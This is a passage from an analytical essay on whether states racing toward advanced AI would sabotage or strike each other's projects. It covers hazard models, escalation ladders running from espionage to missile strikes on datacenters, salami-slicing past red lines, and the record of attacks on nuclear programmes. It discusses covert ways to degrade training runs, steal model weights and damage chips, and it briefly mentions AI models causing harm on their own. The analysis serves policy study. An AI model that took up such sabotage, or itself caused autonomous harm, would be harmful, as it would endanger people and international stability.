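| 8 | Strikes at the jump | Strikes in month 11, when the saving is 8.1 |

After a sudden jump, the leader can predict an attack without knowing its rival's cost. If the danger rises gradually, when the rival attacks depends on that cost. After five months without an attack, the leader knows only that the cost is not 2. If it assumes the cost is 8 and carries on, it may be attacked in month 6.

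Asking the rival would not help much, because a state whose cost is 8 has an incentive to claim that it is 2. Fearon argues that a threat is informative only if making it involves a loss or risk that a less determined state would not accept, such as a real risk of war. So a trailing state may have to do something dangerous to show the leader where its limit is.

The illustration assumes that both governments know the hazard, that sabotage always works and that its cost never changes. It adds the monthly chances together, which slightly overstates the risk (six months at 2 percent each give 11.4 percent, not 12). It also ignores fear of domination, which would make every state strike earlier. The most important simplification is the assumption that sabotage removes the hazard. If the project later resumes where it left off, sabotage has mostly postponed the danger, and the delay is valuable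 mainly if someone uses it to make AI safer.

The states in the table also strike as soon as it is worthwhile, which may not be the best time. If a state could strike only once, it would gain by waiting as long as the hazard kept rising. Each month of delay would expose it to a fairly safe month now and spare it a more dangerous one later, for a net gain of 0.6. Waiting brings no such gain after a jump to a constant hazard. When the hazard rises gradually, the trailing state is therefore tempted to keep postponing its attack, and the catastrophe may come first.

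A catastrophe would harm the leader too. If both governments agreed on the size of the danger, they would share an interest in reducing it, which they don't have in a contest for dominance. They could still come into conflict if the leader thought the danger was much smaller than its rival did, or was willing to risk a catastrophe to gain dominance.

### How a short lead becomes a wide gap

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that sabotage may be unnecessary if AI capabilities never jump suddenly, because no country may gain a large enough lead to dominate the others. A reader defending the original proposal commented on their article that accelerating research could still turn a short head start into a large capability gap.

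Suppose capability, measured on some index, triples every year, and the leader is six months ahead. Its systems score 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7 times as high as its rival's. If research runs ten times faster in both countries, the same six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace, and the leader's systems score 3^5 = 243 times as high.

The gap also widens at every speed in between. The factor is 3 if research runs at twice the old pace and 9 at four times. METR estimated roughly the twofold pace for Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks in October 2026. An intelligence officer who correctly reported every month that the country was six months behind would miss the change. Smooth acceleration can therefore create a motive for preventive attack without an obvious date for it.

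However, nobody knows how to convert capability scores into the odds of winning a conflict, which the commitment model needs. A score 243 times as high does not make a country 243 times as strong. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that many advantages from advanced AI will take years to appear, because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture products. Progress in biology and strategic decision-making may be especially slow because so many causes interact. If Mazarr is right, the gap in military power could stay fairly narrow even as the gap between the countries' AI models became enormous.

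The length of time by which the leader is ahead may also change. A leader that kept its best models for its own researchers could pull further ahead, or its rival could catch up by stealing a model. The reader who replied to Wildeford and Delaney thinks stealing a model is arguably itself a maiming attack.

### What leaders would have to believe

Governments act on their estimates of these quantities. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out a framework for judging when a race to AGI might lead to such an attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables:

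- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems

A fast shift in power does not by itself lead a government to attack, because speed is only one factor in the decision. A government might expect to lose power quickly and still hold back because sabotage seemed unlikely to work or too expensive. It might also expect to live peacefully with a stronger rival, as many countries already do.

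Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack is more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and reaches the same conclusion. According to findings quoted in Import AI, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever gets there first.

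The finding about monopolies fits the two-period model, in which a state is most tempted to fight when it is strong but expects to weaken. A country that had AGI first would be in that position as its rival caught up. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry mainly about attacks by a state that is behind, so a government that relied on their proposal alone might overlook the danger of an attack by the leading state. However, sabotage such as a covert cyberattack could be fairly likely even if war remained very unlikely.

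If expectations create the pressure to attack, warning governments about powerful AI could make them more dangerous to one another. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, who can either explain to leaders how much AI may change the world or mostly keep quiet and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. Keeping quiet also has a serious drawback, because leaders who know little about AI cannot prepare for accidents or negotiate limits.

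Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders perceive. Stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, so even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack.

An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, gives some evidence that beliefs shape people's choices in this way, though it cannot show what a president would do in a real crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response by the United States, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, and they disagreed about that because they defined AGI differently.

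Official Chinese views, as far as they are known, suggest that Beijing does not feel this pressure yet. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and consider the use of AI throughout the economy as important as the power of the best models. They also think open-source models, although less powerful, offer lasting advantages in winning influence around the world. This evidence is second-hand and cannot show what China's leaders conclude in private.

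Those views could also change faster than the technology does. Delaney notes that if Chinese experts remain sceptical of large language models and the models succeed anyway, China may be left working on alternative designs. Its leaders could then suddenly realise that they had fallen behind, even though American progress had been smooth. Such a change in belief can cause the same crisis as a sudden jump in capability, and is harder for outsiders to predict.

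### Whether gradual progress calms rivals

Sarah Kreps and Michael Mazarr draw opposite conclusions about slow progress toward advanced AI. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals can do and where they would draw a red line. Mazarr thinks slow and uneven progress will reduce the temptation to attack, because neither side will be able to gain complete dominance at any single moment.

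Kreps builds on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When governments cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones, they assume the worst, and each may think it should strike before the other grows stronger. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is hidden in code and data. Kreps therefore argues that faster development could be safer, provided rivals can see it happening.

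This argument depends on moderate transparency, meaning that governments and competing companies can see signs of progress such as benchmark results or the scale of training runs. It also depends on AGI making crises easier to manage. Kreps imagines systems that would help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret sanctions or a blockade, and that different countries could test against shared assumptions. A third assumption is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. That now looks far too long, because Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for accelerating AI research. A shorter wait would leave less time for miscalculation, but also less time to build the transparency the argument depends on.

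The hazard illustration supports Kreps's claim that ambiguity is dangerous, because a gradual rise leaves the leader guessing when its rival will strike. It gives less support to the remedy of faster research, because if AI improves smoothly, there may be no recognisable arrival of AGI to end the uncertainty. Faster research would also turn the same head start into a larger capability gap, which strengthens the motive for preventive attack. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, so a faster race could increase the chance of the accidents that rivals fear.

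Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small advances, probably over a longer time than some forecasters expect. Progress will reach some fields well before others, and may require approaches beyond today's large language models. Neither country would then face a rival that was suddenly ahead in everything. Mazarr expects leaders to notice this, and to see that attacks on AI infrastructure would be impractical and extremely risky. He therefore favours a strategy of restraint and resilience over threats of sabotage.

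Uneven progress might reassure a government that feared domination, but it would reassure one that feared losing control of AI less, because a system could cause a disaster without surpassing people in every field. Mazarr accepts that serious incidents could accumulate along the way, including some in which AI models cause harm on their own, and thinks they may be the main danger. He argues that attacking a rival's datacenters would be the wrong response, because these incidents would not give any one country complete dominance.

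Mazarr also acknowledges that leaders might be tempted to attack if they expected the advantages of AI to arrive quickly. So he and Kreps agree that perceptions matter, and differ mainly over whether governments can interpret gradual progress correctly. The disagreement between researchers over Anthropic's threshold counts against Mazarr's argument, because a foreign government would know even less than those researchers did and could easily raise a false alarm.

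Poor information can also make a government too calm. Another commenter on Delaney's essay expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, while its military uses developed out of sight. A rival that noticed only the commercial product would see no reason to strike, even if it was losing its last chance to do so.

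## The escalation ladder and small steps that never cross a line

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of an escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses that runs from mild and covert to severe and open. They expect a trailing state to start with the milder measures and move up the list if those fail, rather than go straight from suspicion to missiles.

### The rungs and the boundaries between them

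| Rung | Examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* | What changes at this rung |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, staff devices and buildings | Nothing breaks |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | The project suffers, but its owners may not know why |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on datacenters or their power plants | The target knows that someone attacked it |
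| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes on datacenters or their power plants | People may die |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many datacenters, threats to assets unrelated to AI | The conflict spreads beyond the dangerous project |

(Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever steals them has the model.)

The boundaries between rungs let an attacker show restraint. A state that deletes a developer's code but leaves the building standing has damaged the project without killing anyone, and both governments can see that it stopped there. MIRI adds that a ladder gives the target a chance to back down. A ladder is also useful to an attacker that doesn't know whether a mild measure will work, and escalating step by step may convince a sceptical target that the attacker is serious.

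Hendrycks and his co-authors want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know about it, know that the other knows, and so on. A cyberattack on a power plant could be an attempt to interrupt a training run or the start of a war. A government that already expects attacks on AI projects has some reason to believe that the target was the training run, and its rival can count on that.

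The escalation ladder comes from the Cold War. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, made it famous in 1965 with a 44-rung version ending in all-out nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about strategy in the same years, explained why some rungs make better stopping places than others. Two enemies can settle on using no poison gas without discussing it, but they could hardly settle on using a little that way, because they would have to work out how much, where and against whom. Most boundaries on the AI ladder are as clear as the one between no gas and some gas. For example, a missile either has hit a datacenter or hasn't.

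Governments would still have to agree on what the rungs are. The example ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* names neither killings nor nuclear attacks, but Delaney's ranking of China's options includes both. Delaney places frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers between unattributed sabotage and missile strikes, and ends the list with nuclear weapons, including a detonation high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country. A secret assassination is hard to place on the *Superintelligence Strategy* ladder because it would be covert like the second rung and lethal like the fourth.

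### Responses without matching provocations

The ladder ranks responses, but to deter others, a state also needs to convey which level of AI progress would bring which response. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't match levels of progress to responses. It classes preparing cyberattacks as a "tame" technical task, but defining escalation thresholds and signalling intent as a "wicked" problem, which is open-ended and has no clear test of success.

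The gap matters little if danger appears at a single threshold, because there is then one main provocation and states need the ladder only to decide how hard to respond. If danger rises gradually, they also have to decide how much danger justifies each of the ladder's few rungs.

Suppose a laboratory makes twenty improvements to its AI researchers, and each one speeds up research by 12 percent. Together they make research 1.12^20 ≈ 9.6 times as fast, close to the tenfold pace Hendrycks and his co-authors use as an example. A rival that moves up the ladder only after a single improvement of 50 percent or more would still be on the bottom rung, spying, when the last improvement arrived.

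The rival could instead respond to the total speedup. It might plan covert sabotage at 2, overt cyberattacks at 4 and missile strikes at 8. The laboratory would pass these levels at its seventh, thirteenth and nineteenth improvements. A graduated threat is therefore still possible when progress is smooth, but its thresholds look arbitrary. The nineteenth improvement, which raises the speedup from 7.7 to 8.6, is much like the eighteenth, yet it would trigger missile strikes. A president would have to explain why this improvement justified a risk of war when the previous one had not, and the leading state might reasonably doubt that any president would try.

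The rival would also need to know the total acceleration. Even with inside access to Anthropic, METR could not rule out an acceleration as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. More than seven successive improvements of 12 percent fit within that range. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a whole rung of the escalation ladder.

### Slicing past a red line

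Salami-slicing means advancing in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Schelling compared it to a child whose parents have forbidden swimming. The child sits on the bank with both feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step is clearly swimming.

In Fearon's bargaining model, a state gains territory through a series of small demands. This works even if both sides know exactly where they stand, because each time the victim is better off yielding than going to war. Uncertainty about the line gives the advancing state another opportunity, which the political scientist Dan Altman has studied in territorial disputes. His *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) treats a crisis as a contest between one state that draws red lines and another that looks for ways around them. The second state usually does this through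 a fait accompli, which *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines as a deliberate change to the status quo, made without the adversary's consent, that forces the adversary to accept the new situation or try to reverse it.

Red lines that contain grey areas are the most vulnerable. Altman collected every seizure of land by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a geographical grey area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. That is a large share, since most of the world's land is clearly on one side of a border. States also gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening an owner into handing it over. Altman's case studies of the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis also show states looking for gains they could make without an open attack. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western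 part of the city and the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, so each side left the other to decide whether to fire first.

States still use this method. *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of the book *Taking Territory*, says that states bent on conquest used to start a war and then try to occupy large territories, but since 1945 they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war.

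Altman and Miller apply this reasoning to nuclear proliferation, where a government can draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. They ask how a state seeking the bomb could exploit weaknesses in each line to advance while limiting the punishment.

A line at fully automated AI research would have many grey areas. A laboratory could automate everything except the final choice of which model to train, or divide the work among several companies so that none of them ran the whole process. Either approach would bring most of the speed of a recursion without clearly meeting its definition.

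MIRI and Delaney both object that the proposal is vulnerable to salami-slicing. Delaney describes a strategy in which the United States slowly adds computing capacity and enlarges its training runs, so that China never sees a break in the trend that would prompt it to intervene. In MIRI's version, progress is gradual even without such a strategy, because better models make AI researchers steadily more productive. MIRI compares this to the incremental advances familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan. The first condition on its checklist for successful deterrence is that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line, and gradual progress toward automated research does not meet that condition.

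A threat's effect depends on whether the small steps are deliberate. A government that takes them on purpose can stop when the risk grows too high. If the progress comes from companies competing for customers, their government has to restrain them first, and there may be no official keeping track of the steps. Land grabs are an imperfect guide to commercial progress, because each one is somebody's decision on a particular day.

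### Whether an ambiguous threat deters

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. If the leader can't tell what point would trigger an attack, it may become cautious well before reaching it. They think America's vague threat of nuclear retaliation has protected its power grid from cyberattack in this way. They also point out that laws constrain people even though they use loose terms such as "reasonable". But they agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations.

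The legal comparison is weak. "Reasonable" gets its meaning from courts applying it to case after case, in rulings people can read, but no court would rule on whether a training run had gone too far.

The power grid is a better example, but deterrence may not be what has protected it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because they need scarce human experts. Some of America's rivals may have left the grid alone because they couldn't do lasting damage to it. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage of expertise, so the deterrent will face a harder test in the coming years.

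Delaney offers the example of Russian aircraft and drones that enter the airspace of NATO countries. Nobody knows exactly what would lead a NATO member to shoot one down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that nobody would. The example is persuasive up to a point, but both sides can tell when a jet has crossed a border, and only the response is uncertain. With gradual AI progress, it is also unclear whether a violation has occurred. Russia also keeps making incursions, which suggests that an unclear threat moderates a rival more than it stops one. Delaney claims only that ambiguity could keep the United States from "fully racing".

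A simple calculation shows when ambiguity would work. Suppose the leader believes its rival will attack at one of the twenty improvements, each equally likely. The chance of an attack is 1 in 20 at the first improvement. If no attack comes, the chance rises to 1 in 19 at the second and reaches 1 in 8 by the thirteenth. Suppose also that the leader gains 1 unit from an improvement if no attack follows, and loses *A* units if one does. Going ahead is worthwhile while the chance of an attack is below 1/(1 + *A*).

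| Cost of an attack to the leader | Improvements it will risk | Speedup it reaches if it escapes attack | Chance of an attack on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 6.9 | 85% |
| 7 | 12 | 3.9 | 60% |
| 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |

Ambiguity keeps the leader from starting only if an attack would do the leader great harm. If an attack would do less harm, the leader starts but stops short of the full speedup, and the rival has usually struck before the leader stops.

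The proposal's escalation ladder may weaken its deterrent. The American threat over the power grid is effective partly because the response might be nuclear. With an escalation ladder, the first response would be mild, perhaps a spoiled training run, and a leader can tolerate that risk. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the leader should fear the further escalation a first attack might start. That is true if the leader couldn't back down in time, but they also recommend the ladder because it gives states the chance to back down.

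The calculation assumes that the leader is sure it will eventually be attacked. If it suspects a bluff, each month without an attack will make it less afraid. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little effect.

### Whether mild attacks can carry a message

Delaney thinks that sabotage can itself reveal the line, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. Delaney argues that China would begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, and that the United States would learn from them that it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja treat this as a last resort for when other communication has failed. They add that if the leading country responds by fortifying its project and refusing to talk, its rivals will also learn something about its intentions.

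This works only if the target notices the attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which makes sabotage hard to detect, but this also makes it harder for the target to recognize the warning. Suppose a fifth of large training runs disappoint for ordinary reasons, sabotage would raise the share to three-fifths, and a developer initially sees a 10 percent chance that a rival is interfering. One disappointing run should raise its estimate to 25 percent, and three in a row to 75 percent. If each run takes three months, the developer would need nine months to reach 75 percent, and its research would keep accelerating during that time.

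A developer that suspected sabotage wouldn't know from that alone who was responsible or what they wanted. At a RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, Predd and colleagues found that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Even if the developer guessed the attacker correctly, it might not know what had prompted the attack. Sabotage after the ninth improvement could be a reaction to that improvement, to the whole trend or to a quarrel over Taiwan.

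An attacker could solve much of this by admitting the sabotage in private. It could name the project and the change it wanted without causing a public crisis for either government. The target would then learn how the attacker got in and close the gap. Even that may help, since giving up a useful weapon shows how much the attacker cares about the issue.

Open attacks are easier to notice, but governments can still misread them. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If trained participants can mistake restraint for aggression, they can probably also mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one.

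The saboteur can also use salami-slicing. A RAND report that reproduces Kahn's ladder examines how Russia, China and Iran have pursued their aims through actions too limited to start a major war with the United States, and have stretched what it will tolerate. A state that began by making a few chips fail could do slightly more damage each month, and the leader would have the same difficulty choosing when to retaliate. Two governments could escalate a long way like this without either having decided to.

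Dialogue is the remaining way to clarify the line, and Hendrycks and Khoja prefer it to learning where the line is through attacks. They propose that states start with ambiguous limits and keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments. The US and Chinese governments discuss AI at the highest level, and it was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

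Talks could give both sides a shared vocabulary and perhaps an agreed measure of research speed. They would be less useful for learning a rival's real limit, because each government gains by claiming to be less tolerant than it is. If both sides believe in a limit, the country that is ahead also learns how far it can safely go.

In slides published by NSI (2018), a research company, Altman warns that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea" against faits accomplis. Altman thinks tripwires are often better and gives West Berlin as the precedent. The small Western garrison there could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the Soviets would have had to attack it to take the city. A tripwire turns a gradual advance into a distinct act. Foreign inspectors in a datacenter might serve as a tripwire for AI, since a government would have to expel them before it could break an agreement unobserved.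 Altman adds that setting up a tripwire can itself be a provocation.

### Sabotage as a permanent condition

All of these replies treat sabotage as a means of getting the leader to stop. Sabotage could also continue indefinitely, with each state slowing the other's AI projects without expecting to end them. David Abecassis of MIRI reports that this is a common result in tabletop exercises about the AI race. The American and Chinese players covertly sabotage each other, and both keep making progress, but more slowly. Abecassis calls this dynamic stable but warns that the sample is limited.

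The political scientist Peter Schram uses the word "hassling" for low-level conflict that a declining state uses to slow its rival's rise, and has modelled how it can avert a preventive war. In the earlier two-period example, the declining state's chance of winning was due to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and war was unavoidable because attacking was worth 1.5 to it and waiting at most 1.1. If steady sabotage lowers its payoff by 0.05 but keeps its later chance of winning at 0.7, waiting is worth up to 1 + (0.7 − 0.1) − 0.05 = 1.55. That is more than the 1.5 from attacking, so peace becomes possible.

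The rising state may prefer this too. If it also loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. To keep the peace, it has to give up 0.95 in the first period, leaving it 0.05, but it can keep 0.4 in the second, for a total of 0.45. It is therefore better off tolerating the sabotage than fighting if the damage lowers its payoff by less than 0.15.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches mutual sabotage by a different argument. It models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the two states cooperated, but in a single round the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. Root then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes, and finds that each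 makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misaligned AI.

Continuous sabotage suits gradual danger in one respect: an attacker can increase the pressure a little whenever its rival speeds up, so nobody has to name a red line. But the pressure would have to keep growing as the AI systems improved. Sabotage that slowed a laboratory's research by a fifth would cancel only two of the twenty improvements. To hold research at twice the old pace when the AI systems could support 9.6 times that pace, sabotage would have to destroy about four-fifths of the laboratory's output, which covert interference may not be able to do. Continuous sabotage could therefore push the attacker up the escalation ladder even if the attacker never became more hostile. And if some sabotage happens every week, the target has less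 reason to treat any one attack as a warning.

The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might also attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without a deterrence regime, and that escalation ladders, inspections and talks make a premature attack less likely.

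Their answer is strong on inspections and talks, since better information directly reduces false alarms, but weaker on the ladder. A state that is unsure of its rival's progress will find a covert attack easier to approve than a missile strike, so having mild options could bring the first attack sooner while making the worst attacks less likely. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often conflicts that start on the lower rungs stay there.

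The games give mixed evidence. Abecassis describes players who settled into sabotage and carried on. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Its developers found that teams playing governments sometimes resort to military action when they see themselves falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Players face no real-world consequences for escalating, so the games are better evidence of what people might consider than of how often a government would escalate.

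Closing off the lower rungs of the escalation ladder could also be dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A leading country that made its laboratories immune to spies and hackers could therefore leave such rivals with only the severe options.

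## Whether sabotage stops an AI project or only delays it

A threat of sabotage deters a government only if the government expects the sabotage to work or fears what would follow it. Strategists call the first case deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted act likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that it can repel an invasion. The second is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the act succeeds, as when a government warns an invader that it will impose economic sanctions.

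MAIM relies at first on deterrence by denial, which discourages a state from starting a project by convincing it that the project will fail. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". Their escalation ladder includes punishment only at the top, as threats to assets unrelated to AI. MIRI, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr, notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But when the prize is large, denial deters only if it makes failure nearly certain.

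Suppose a government values success at 100 units and the project costs 10. If sabotage would defeat the project half of the time, the government can still expect a net gain of 40 units. Denial alone deters it only if sabotage succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, or more than 99 percent if success is worth 1,000 units. A rival whose sabotage works half of the time could also threaten punishment, but the threatened loss would have to exceed 40 units in the first case and 490 in the second. Real governments may be more cautious. MIRI points out that many leaders dislike risk and might give up a project with a good chance of wasting a huge investment, even if the average payoff favoured going ahead.

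### The case that AI projects are easy to damage

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a determined state could sabotage an AI project with a high rate of success. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one. Building underground would add several years and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and a developer that later needed ten times as many chips could hardly enlarge the site. A rival would also have years to sabotage the construction.

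Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would like governments to agree not to fortify datacenters at all. The precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They argue that even a rumour of fortification could make a rival fear that a bid for dominance was under way.

Even a buried datacenter depends on chips that few companies can make and on people who can be bribed or blackmailed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that spying on most AI companies would take little more than one undiscovered flaw in common software. Delaney adds that an attacker might not need to destroy anything. If China tampered with American models, or merely claimed to have, the US government might not dare to use them militarily, which is where a decisive advantage would come from.

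### What Iranian drones did to Amazon's datacenters

The physical part of this argument was tested in March 2026, early in the Iran war, when Iranian drones struck datacenters of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of datacenters meant to fail independently. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later the Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. In the Emirates, AWS could not recover the data in one of three zones.

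Spreading data across zones protects customers from a fire or a power failure, but CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that this protection is limited when an attack destroys several facilities in the same region. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Those with copies elsewhere could carry on, but the rest lost their data permanently.

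Drones can put a datacenter out of use for at least half a year, which supports Hendrycks. Stopping the work done there is harder, because it can move to another datacenter. An AI developer with copies of its model in another region would lose chips and time but keep the model. But it might struggle to find another site for its largest training run, since few sites have that much spare capacity.

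The Gulf sites were also commercial facilities within easy reach of a country already at war, whereas a Chinese strike on a datacenter in Texas would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. In response to the Iranian strikes, the Emirates began considering underground datacenters, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped to prevent this kind of reaction.

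### Why a damaged project can resume

MIRI doubts that any attack short of a major war would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data. They would probably notice interference before pretraining ended, and could go back to the last copy saved before the interference began. They would lose the work done since that copy and the time spent finding the fault.

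Attacks on hardware may also reach only part of their target. Stuxnet, the best-known case of covert sabotage by software, was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. MIRI estimates that it reached about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. An attack on AI chips might miss some of them too, because the chips have different operators and designs, and a defender who noticed the attack could switch machines off before it spread.

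The tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players settled into sabotaging each other also suggest that sabotage does not stop AI development. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted it. However, the people who design and run a game decide how much damage each attack does, so the results partly reflect what they already believed.

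The number of targets is another difficulty. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks a few nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, but ordering them would risk nuclear war.

The number of sites an attacker must sabotage depends on what it wants to stop. One enormous training run may depend on a few data center campuses, so a threat against those is fairly believable. Automated research is likely to be more spread out, because thousands of AIs running separate experiments don't need to be in the same place. An intelligence recursion could therefore be harder to stop than the training run that made it possible.

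Even the delay from heavy damage shrinks over time if the developer can keep buying chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If a developer's stock of chips also doubles every year, losing half of it puts the developer twelve months behind. But if deliveries continue as planned, the delay falls to about five months after one year and a little over two months after two years, because the lost chips make up a smaller share of the total. An attack on the chip industry would have a more lasting effect. If the factories stopped expanding for six months and then resumed, everyone who depended on them would stay six months behind.

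### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have more experience of attacking nuclear programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. These findings help to predict who might attack, but there have been too few bombings to estimate statistically how long an attack delays a programme. The evidence on delay comes from individual cases, which differ widely.

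Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used new Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. It also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before, and ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which Syria never rebuilt. The bombing may not be the only reason, because Syria had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war a few years later.

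Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and even the length of the resulting delay is disputed. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it restores a whole programme. They were never cleanly tested, because Iran was at war again by March 2026.

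An attacker that cannot tell whether it has delayed a project by three months or two years doesn't know when it would need to strike again. This problem would be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure a stockpile of uranium, but they can't measure the ideas a developer's staff would still remember after an attack, which may let them reach the same capability with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence might slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently, because better algorithms, better hardware and methods for training across scattered machines would eventually make large datacenters unnecessary.

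### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Anthropic's voluntary delay of a training run offers a way to estimate how much an interrupted run matters. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

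The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

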